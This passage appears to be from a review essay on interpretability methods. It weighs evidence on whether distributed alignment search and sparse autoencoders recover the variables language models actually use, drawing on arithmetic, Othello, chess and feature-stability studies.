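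A model also needs the carry more when it writes out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies distributed alignment to four-digit sums in which every line states the incoming and outgoing carry. Its prompts change the incoming carry and hold the rest of the arithmetic fixed. Because the carry appears as a word in the text and the next line of working depends on it, a model could easily use a carry in this setting but not when it answers immediately.

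### Fourteen on the way to February

The best evidence that the accounts describe one mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" in Llama-3.1 8B, one of the benchmark's models. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Earlier researchers had found that models arrange the months in a circle, but the model does not answer by moving six steps around this circle from August.

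The study began with DAS. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, a small subspace at the last token contained the starting month, and swapping it worked almost every time. After that block, the accuracy of these swaps fell by about 80 points, while swapping a subspace for the answer became almost perfectly accurate. The pattern was much the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

This located the answer but didn't show how the model represented it. To find out, the researchers swapped the subspace between tasks. Copying it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. The swap gave the predicted number, with or without an extra hundred, in more than 60% of cases, and it never made the model output a month. The researchers think the extra hundred appears because counting months doesn't require the model to represent hundreds.

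The swap also distinguished sums that lead to the same month. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the swap recovered the right total in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total (30 in the October example) into a month.

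DAS could have scored nearly perfectly here on a benchmark that named "the resulting month" as its variable. That label would have been misleading, because the subspace holds a total that the model has not yet converted to a month. The difference shows up only in the swap into another task.

The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the subspace and found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. Zeroing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the block lowered it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period, so in this model the neurons and the circles describe the same mechanism.

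They also offer a partial explanation of how a model adds angles. In Llama, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading from the starting point and the other from the number of steps, which is the kind of product the cosine formula needs. For ordinary sums, both readings in every neuron mix the two numbers, so the match with the formula is less clear.

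The fast circles help distinguish neighboring numbers. The slow circle separates every number up to 100, but neighbors are only 3.6° apart on it, whereas they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. When the researchers zeroed just the two neurons for odd and even, the model's predictions spread to neighboring answers.

One test was less convincing. The researchers trained probes to find the circles in ordinary sums, then used the probes to set the total in the other tasks. The answers changed as predicted, but only after the researchers had made the circles ten times larger than normal.

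### A carry with decimals

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a variable much closer to the benchmark's. They asked Qwen3-4B, a model that reads and writes numbers digit by digit, to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs the carry from columns it has not yet written. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

They suggest that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" and rounds it down. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right of the current one, the potential is

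$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

and the true carry is the whole part of $\Phi$. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so at the hundreds column $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. For 36 + 59, it would be 1.5 at the tens column.

If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, its errors should cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and they do. The best-fitting curve has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model should get the carry wrong about 16% of the time when $\Phi$ is 0.05 away from a whole number, and almost never when $\Phi$ is near 1.5.

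The errors could also arise if the model computes a whole-number carry from only the next one or two columns to the right. When $\Phi$ is 0.99, the carry depends on columns far to the right, so such a model would fail on the same sums. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a limit.

They also intervened in the last layer, pushing activations from the average for "answer 4, carry 1" towards the average for "answer 5, carry 2". The output changed from 4 to 5, and sums near the boundary needed a smaller push. But the two averages differ in the answer as well as the carry, and the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next digit, so a push towards 5 should produce more 5s whether or not the model has a carry variable.

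An ordinary probe recovered the whole-number carry with 97% accuracy. This supports the benchmark's choice of variable, at least in a model that handles one digit at a time, though less strongly than a successful swap would. Gemma-2 also handles digits one at a time, but no method found the carry in it. The two results come from different models, sums and tests, so they don't settle whether splitting numbers into digits makes a model compute a carry.

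### Black and white, mine and theirs

The best-known case of a mislabeled variable comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs and turn over each other's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, but probes with an extra nonlinear layer reached 1.7%. These results seemed to show that the model represented the board, but not in a linear form.

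Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes were wrong only about 1% of the time in the later layers. Pushing activations along the probes' directions also changed which moves the model treated as legal, as if the disc now belonged to the other player.

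Let $s$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then $m = st$ is +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. If the model stores $m$, the color is $s = mt$, and no linear probe can compute a product of $m$ and $t$. A nonlinear probe can, which is why it did so well with the wrong labels, black and white.

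The Othello case also shows that Mueller and colleagues' two explanations for the missing carry variable, that the model has no such variable or that it encodes one nonlinearly, may describe the same situation. A variable can look nonlinear because the model stores a different variable from which the first can be computed.

After the relabeling, further work on the game, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that the model picks legal moves with many separate heuristics.

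### Concepts without a name

The chess program AlphaZero offers a closer example of variables that people lack than "mine", for which we already have a word. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along the line of play it selected with those along a worse line it had searched. They looked for directions that separate the two, so they needed no list of human concepts. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the concept from examples and if the direction was hard to construct from the activations that human games produce.

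They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, with AlphaZero's moves but no verbal description. Afterwards, all four solved more new positions of the same kind than they had before. With four players, practice alone might explain some of the improvement. Later layers also may not use a direction that separates good lines from bad ones. Still, this is the only case here in which the researchers taught a concept without first being able to describe it.

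The cases differ in how researchers found the variable, and in what people could call it once they had seen it:

| Case | Variable one might expect | Variable reported | How researchers found it | Can people name it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Carry | Rough size and last digit | Transcoder latents, trained without labels | Yes |
| Two-digit sums, GPT-J | Carry | Positions on four circles and a line | Fourier transform, then fitted curves | Yes, as remainders and size |
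| Arithmetic, Llama3-8B | Steps of an algorithm | Ranges, remainders and similar patterns | Patching to pick neurons, then a list of rules | Yes, for 91% of the top neurons |
| Months, Llama-3.1 8B | Place on a circle of months | Total before conversion to a month | DAS, then swaps between tasks | Yes |
| Long sums, Qwen3-4B | Whole-number carry | Carry with decimals | Plots and probes | Yes, by a formula |
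| Othello | Black or white | Mine or theirs | Linear probes with new labels | Yes |
| Chess, AlphaZero | None in particular | New chess concepts | Contrast between good and bad lines | Only by examples |

In these cases, models compute with variables that researchers hadn't named, so the second premise of the bias argument holds for at least some tasks. The cases give much less support to the third premise, that dictionaries capture those variables. Only the first case relies on anything like a dictionary, and Peng and colleagues use it as one of their two main examples of finding a model's concepts this way. In Othello and the months task, supervised methods found the variable once researchers tried different labels or a different test.

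We also can't infer from the list how common unnameable variables are, because researchers write up the variables they can describe, and most of the methods in the table depend on someone recognizing a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their rules by what people can identify. They inspected the 9% of neurons that fitted none of the rules and found patterns they couldn't clearly identify. Those neurons may be noise, or they may respond to something nobody has thought of a rule for.

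## Does a high supervised score show that the model uses the variable?

DAS leads by 16 points on the carry, a variable Llama-3.1 may not have, which casts some doubt on its other leads. Gradient descent adjusts the DAS subspace until swapping it produces the predicted answers, so a high score shows that the search found such a subspace. The swap may have changed a variable the model uses, or it may have pushed the activation into a state that produces the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

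### A direction that shouldn't work

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and outputs $x$ again:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The input reaches the output through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ also contains the input, but its weight is zero, so changing it doesn't affect the output. They call $h_1$ disconnected. Changing $h_2$ would affect the output, but $h_2$ is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant.

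With 1 as the base input and 5 as the second input, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the swap replaces | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses the direction $v = (1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$. The projection onto $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ for the base activation and $5/\sqrt2$ for the second. Multiplying the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, by $v$ gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

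This direction gets a perfect score without changing $h_3$. The two inputs differ along $h_1$. The swap transfers half of that difference to $h_2$, which no ordinary input does, and the change in $h_2$ affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the order of the names, and name movers in later layers read it. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between them but contributes little to the task. They trained one DAS direction inside this block and another in the residual stream just after it, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A score above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the swap.

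| Place of the swap | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block of layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Swapping all of the MLP block's activations slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer, while swapping them along a single direction removes nearly half of that preference. Most of the single-direction effect disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Such parts are easy to find because the block has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

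Memorized names can't explain the result, since the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is evidence against the idea that the block had learned to represent the order of the names.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations will usually lie partly in directions that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. They show this with $h_3$ in the toy network. Removing the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so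 by that test even the network's real pathway looks like an illusion.

This example is weaker than it looks because the remainder is shorter than length 1, and the effect of a swap shrinks with the square of the length. Makelov and colleagues rescale directions to length 1, and after rescaling the output is 5. This reduces the apparent illusion, although a footnote in the reply says rescaling would make it worse. The toy network also doesn't show that the test works. Its output is a single number, so the remainder of any direction that affects the output lies along (0, 2, 1), and the suspicious direction passes as easily as $h_3$.

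The reply is more convincing about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The swap inside the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three swaps of this strength together would change the answer. Still, because a localization benchmark counts changed answers, this direction would have scored very badly on one.

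Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair may only produce the second prompt's answer. They say that because DAS has trained parameters, researchers should train it on many examples and test it on different ones.

The two groups agree about the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction there, then calculated, without DAS, the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and random directions give about 0.03. They recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which no layer's output can bypass. Mueller and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both search the residual stream, so the illusion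 in its original form isn't a strong objection to their scores.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is free enough

DAS can only rotate the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if a featurizer can be any invertible map, including one that bends and folds the space of activations. They proved that any causal model that solves a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

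1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the causal model's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that an activation identifies its input. A featurizer can therefore compute the named variable from the activation, put its value in one coordinate and keep everything else in the others. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which the inverse map can send to any activation. By the third assumption, one of those activations gives the predicted output, so the featurizer can get the right result by doing the causal model's calculation itself.

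The experiments used a reversible neural network as the featurizer. On the equality task from the original DAS paper, it scored over 80% on small networks with random weights. On a version of the indirect-object task, it reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models. It also aligned the causal model with fully trained Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, though less accurately. Those two models never learn the task, so the problem extends to networks the theorem doesn't cover.

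The featurizer failed on the causal model that stores the identity of the first object, which stayed near 50%, as it had with DAS. The featurizer could fit 1,000 training examples but not 1.28 million, which suggests that it was too small for the map the theorem describes.

When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the researchers could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia, but the alignment for the trained model was still perfect. The untrained model's score therefore seems to have depended on particular names.

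The dilemma in the title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a model stores in another form, but if they allow any map, even a perfect score is very little evidence that the model uses the variable.

### What linear maps rule out

The best evidence for linear maps comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm. The task has three conditions, A, B and C, and the answer is true if A and B both hold or B and C both hold. A network can compute the two combinations separately, or it can check B and then check whether A or C holds. In networks trained to use the first method, linear maps scored almost perfectly for that method and about 75% for the second. In networks trained to use the second method, they scored about 65% for the first. With the reversible network as featurizer, the correct and incorrect methods scored almost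 the same.

Scores for linear maps also rose as the 410-million-parameter Pythia learned the indirect-object task, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations but say they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

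*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some independent support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form. The circles for numbers and months fit this pattern, because each lies in a plane that a linear method can swap. However, most searches have used linear methods, which would tend to miss non-linear cases. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have clearly non-linear representations.

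Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a variable that no competent model should have. In a made-up grammar, the subject's gender decides the number of the verb, so "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The one-billion-parameter Pythia model has one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the verb. A linear map that joined the two made gender control the verb, a result the researchers call a parasite feature. This happened in the residual stream, where the earlier illusion is less of a concern.

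Their map is slightly freer than DAS, since it can also stretch and skew two of the coordinates after the rotation. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two inputs differ by $\Delta$ along a direction $d$, and not at all along a direction $s$ that is at right angles to $d$ and controls the output. Swapping along a direction of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ between them moves the activation along $s$ by

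$$\Delta\cos\theta\sin\theta = \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\sin 2\theta \le \tfrac{\Delta}{2}$$

A rotation can therefore transfer at most half of the difference, as in the toy network, where a difference of 4 along $h_1$ became 2 along $h_2$. Stretching removes this limit. Restricting DAS to rotations weakens parasites but doesn't exclude them, because half the difference may be enough to change the answer. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce parasites under stricter conditions. Plain DAS with one direction also had a noticeable effect even on the made-up grammar.

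For the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, they used their map to find a plane at layer 20 in which the activations separate by carry along one diagonal, while moving along the perpendicular diagonal changes the answer by 10. When they applied the same method to subject number in Pythia, which is a real variable, they found directions that could line up, so that activations for plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

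Removing the carry plane reduced Llama's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the plane plays little part in normal addition, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the same information about the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, whereas a carry should change it only by 10.

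### Which safeguards do the benchmarks use?

Probes raise a similar problem because they can learn a property that the model doesn't use. One check is a control task, in which the probe has to learn an arbitrary rule. If it does well on that too, its success on the real property is weaker evidence about the model. Arora and colleagues adapted this idea to interventions in CausalGym. Another check is to run the method on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym and the original DAS paper sometimes found above-chance scores on random networks, so the right baseline for a trained model may be higher than chance.

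| Safeguard | RAVEL | MIB |
|---|---|---|
| New test material | New cities and verbs, and new prompts | Separate test examples |
| Control task | None as such, though the verb forms work as one | None in the published scores |
| Untrained model | None in the published scores | None in the published scores |
| Limit on the subspace | Several sizes tried | 16 directions for the carry, an eighth of the stream for cities |

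The verb forms are the most reassuring of these cases, because even multi-task DAS couldn't separate them on new verbs. There is no similar result for the original DAS, because its loss didn't reward isolation.

Testing on new material catches memorization, which is how it exposed the alignment with untrained Pythia. It doesn't catch parasites, because they can work on new material too. A direction that separates men from women still works for new nouns, and the direction in GPT-2's MLP block still worked with new names and templates.

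Limiting the number of directions may not prevent the illusion, since a single direction was enough to produce it in GPT-2 and 100 directions made it only a little stronger. The number matters more for a variable with many values, such as country, because each extra direction can link another piece of information to another answer. An eighth of Llama-3.1's residual stream is 512 directions, and the accuracy formula has no penalty for using them all.

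The random-subspace scores from Muratore and Mathis show how much better DAS does than an arbitrary swap, but not how well DAS would do if researchers trained it on a nonsense variable.

### How much of the lead is in doubt?

The doubts are greatest for the carry, where a parasite could produce the entire lead. This remains a conjecture because Sutter and colleagues examined their own plane rather than the benchmark's 16-dimensional subspace, but they studied the same model at the same token.

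The gains that Arad and colleagues report for non-linear methods are also hard to interpret. Without a score for the same methods on an untrained model, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from Llama.

On the other variables, swapping neurons also achieves nearly half of DAS's lead, so the freedom to rotate the axes can't explain that part. Parasites can still affect neuron swaps, though. For two random directions at right angles, swapping the best choice of neurons transfers about a third of the difference, compared with half for DAS.

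MFA gives a tighter estimate because it finds its directions without labels. At the best layer, DAS leads latents by an average of 10.7 points on the six city scores, and MFA recovers 8.3 of those points. On answer position, DAS leads by 26.6 points, and MFA recovers 10.1. Training on the benchmark's prompts may have helped MFA, but that training used no correct answers. That leaves about 2 points of the lead on cities, and 16 or 17 on answer position, that depend on directions only a supervised search has found.

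## Do sparse dictionaries recover the model's own variables?

Even if doubts about DAS are justified, the bias argument also requires that sparse dictionaries do badly on country or answer position because their latents match the variables the model really uses. Human labels can't test this, because the bias argument is that the labels themselves are wrong. Researchers can instead check whether two dictionaries trained on the same model agree, and whether either does better than a dictionary of random directions.

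### Same model, different starting point

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Dictionaries also differed between seeds at several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

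Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Canonical units would be parts that every good dictionary finds, whatever its size or random seed.

Low agreement between dictionaries is hard to interpret. If a model has far more variables than a dictionary can hold, two dictionaries could each contain real ones and still overlap very little. High agreement would also prove little by itself. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time on the same data, yet in CausalGym the first component had almost no effect on the choice between "is" and "are".

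### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there may be one correct list of features, and that dictionaries disagree because they are too small to hold it. All three also helped write the position paper on known and unknown concepts.

They start from an assumption about how a model represents a text $x$:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

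Here, $f(x)$ is the model's vector for the text, the columns of $A$ are $M$ directions of length 1, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each of the $M$ features is present. No entry of $z(x)$ is negative, and at most $K$ entries are above zero. The directions must also be different enough from one another that

$$\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. The difference between two lists of $K$ features has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so this condition stops two different lists from producing the same vector.

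Their uniqueness theorem adds a further assumption, which they call richness. Every set of $K$ features must occur together in some texts, and in such varied proportions that no finite collection of linear rules covers them all. Now take a second dictionary that meets the same condition on its directions and also describes every vector exactly. It must be the first dictionary in a different order if any of the following is true:

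- It has the same number of directions and the same maximum number of active features.
- It never needs as many as $K$ active features.
- It has fewer directions and always needs fewer than $2K$ active features.

No rival can therefore use fewer features per text, and a rival with a smaller vocabulary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

Richness is a demanding assumption, and the sentences about Mary and John don't meet it. In the simplest description, each activation is the sum of one part for the indirect object, one for the subject and one for the order of the names. The theorem would require sentences for every combination of three such parts, including three indirect objects at once, and no such sentence exists. The name-position pairs can therefore describe the same activations with two latents per sentence instead of three, without contradicting the theorem.

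Even the dictionary that Makelov and colleagues regard as the worst case satisfies richness. It has one latent for each complete combination of names and order, so only one latent is active at a time. If no two of its directions are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, the theorem implies that it is the unique efficient description of those activations. But the name mover head that Makelov and colleagues studied responds to the order separately from the names. So even where the theorem applies exactly, the most economical description of a set of activations can differ from the one that later computation depends on.

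### What larger dictionaries should recover

Real dictionaries are smaller than $M$ and only approximate the activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents, a suitable sparsity setting and nearly the best possible reconstruction will recover every feature for which

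$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The common features come first, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones without losing the common ones.

Their example is a person who looks out each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. In a tiny vocabulary, "sidewalktree" might be a useful word. But to describe a tree alone, the person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and would then have as many words as someone who started with "tree" and "sidewalk". The proof excludes features that always occur together, because no data could separate them. A further theorem allows one-way dependence, as when every text about jazz is also about music.

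The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Making a dictionary 32 times larger then guarantees less than six times as many features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the guarantee covers.

To test the theory, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on vectors from two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used 90 million texts. The researchers counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose had used. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When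 the researchers matched latents by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

They also trained dictionaries on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of these dictionaries, while principal components matched at most 15% of the time (median 1%). The overlap is therefore hard to explain by similarity between the collections alone.

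The third test concerned splitting. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active for most words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". With 2,048 latents, "ab" and "ap" had separate latents, and the closest match to a general "a" latent was active for only 24% and 34% of these words. The largest dictionary had both the specific latents and a general one, which was active for 95% and 93%. The drop in the general latent's coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents per text as the largest, so too strict a limit on active latents may cause much of the splitting.

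These results are consistent with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, which is only 2% of the largest dictionary. A model could have a stable set of common features while most latents in a very large dictionary varied from run to run. About 11,000 latents in the largest dictionary for one embedding model had a close match in the largest dictionary for the other, so some of the rarer latents are stable too.

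The theory is the best support so far for the claim that dictionaries find something real, but it covers only representation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested it on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and they suggest a language model's residual stream as a natural next place to test it. Neither the equation nor the experiments include any later computation, so a feature could be atomic in their sense without affecting any output.

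The theory's developers also suggest that any sparse system of description, human or artificial, tends towards the same concepts, and they point to the large overlap in basic vocabulary between human languages. If they are right, dictionaries may well recover a model's features, but those features will mostly be ones that people already have words for. That would strengthen the bias argument's premise that dictionaries capture the model's variables, but weaken its premise that those variables differ from the researchers'.

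### What each design can detect

An SAE's training uses no labels, but its designers make assumptions about what a concept looks like. Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that each SAE design can detect only concepts of certain shapes. This limit comes from the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes the latents' values.

In the basic design, a latent is active when $w\cdot x + b$ is above zero, where $w$ is its row of encoder weights. The latent is therefore active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. If a model stores the size of a number along a straight line, a latent can respond to every number above 150, but no latent can respond only to numbers between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that does respond only to numbers in that range.

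If the model arranges values in a circle, as it does with months, a flat boundary can separate any run of neighboring months from the rest, but not June and December alone, because they lie on opposite sides of the circle.

In TopK designs, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values instead of applying a boundary to each one, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents as well as on its own concept. If each concept has its own latent and $k = 32$, at least 18 of the concepts in a text that involves 50 will have no active latent. When a text involves only five concepts, the encoder can fill the other 27 places with latents that only reduce reconstruction error.

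The penalty in the basic design causes a different distortion by pulling every active value towards zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in a small artificial network by fixing which latents were active and refitting their values. The values rose by 22.5% in an SAE with the penalty and hardly changed in a TopK SAE.

All these designs give each latent a single direction. The circles that models use for addition each lie in a plane, so a dictionary needs several latents to represent each circle. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that this need not be a problem. They found that small groups of latents could trace out the curved arrangements of dates and colors. But if the model's variable is a position on the curve, it corresponds to the whole group rather than to any single latent.

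A researcher who switches from one sparse dictionary design to another may find different concepts in the same model. The dictionaries are all unsupervised, but they can't all correctly describe which shapes the model uses.

### Random directions as a baseline

If an SAE learns the model's features, it should do much better than a dictionary that can't learn them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), starting with artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

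The synthetic activations were vectors of 100 numbers, generated from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. One of these was BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents across a whole batch of activations. It came close to only 3 directions.

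When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This fits the recovery principle, which guarantees recovery of only the common features. It also shows that stability across seeds is a poor guide to accuracy. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries varied more from seed to seed than ReLU dictionaries with the standard penalty, even at the same sparsity, but TopK recovered the most directions in these tests.

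For real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds. The first kept its directions at their random starting values and learned only which inputs should activate each latent. The second could change its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. The third kept its encoder weights random and learned the directions. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. The editing score is the mean of RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores, as SAEBench computes it.

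| Dictionary | Share of variation rebuilt (JumpReLU design) | Editing score (BatchTopK design) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions stay near their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions stay random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights stay random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In a probing test that used a single latent per concept, a BatchTopK dictionary of fully random directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues think that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. When a language model judged how easily people could describe the latents, dictionaries whose directions stayed near their initial values scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

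The most striking comparison, in which the near-random dictionary equals or beats the trained one at editing, is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random $r$ is nearly at right angles to whatever direction the model uses. Training can therefore choose $u$ so that $d$ has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that direction, which is a lot of learning for a "random" baseline.

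Fully random directions are a fairer test, and they do worse. Swapping nothing would score about 0.5. Random directions gain roughly 0.1 over that and trained dictionaries gain more than 0.2, so training does find directions that are useful for editing. Still, a mask trained with labels can achieve part of that gain with directions unrelated to the model, and a dictionary can score as well as any other while its directions are well short of the 0.7 similarity that counts as a match in the stability studies. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents are the model's variables.

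Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. They suggest that researchers would have more reason to trust a new design if it clearly beat these baselines.

### Latents that don't do what they seem to

Even a latent with exactly the right direction may be useless if it is never active at the right time. Bal studied this in an artificial network that compresses 32 features into 8 numbers. The network kept 22 of the features and dropped the other 10, and Bal tested whether an SAE could recover the 22 from the compressed activations. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some latent's direction, and then tested each matched latent by intervention.

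In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents were inert, meaning they were never active when their feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert. Some inert latents had almost exactly the right direction, with a similarity of 0.9998.

One cause is that a crowded network stores features in opposite pairs. If two features point in exactly opposite directions, a latent that matches one also matches the other when the sign is ignored. But the latent is active only for the first, because its value can't go below zero. An intervention can still change the second feature by pushing the activation backwards along the latent's direction.

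If a latent is zero on both inputs, swapping its value between them changes nothing, even if its direction is exactly right. A dictionary could therefore contain the direction for a variable and still get a low localization score for it, even without any difference between human and machine concepts.

It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Bal also checked a public SAE for GPT-2 Small against 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a closely matching latent, and 1 of those 7 latents was inert. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests the dictionary hadn't separated those concepts.

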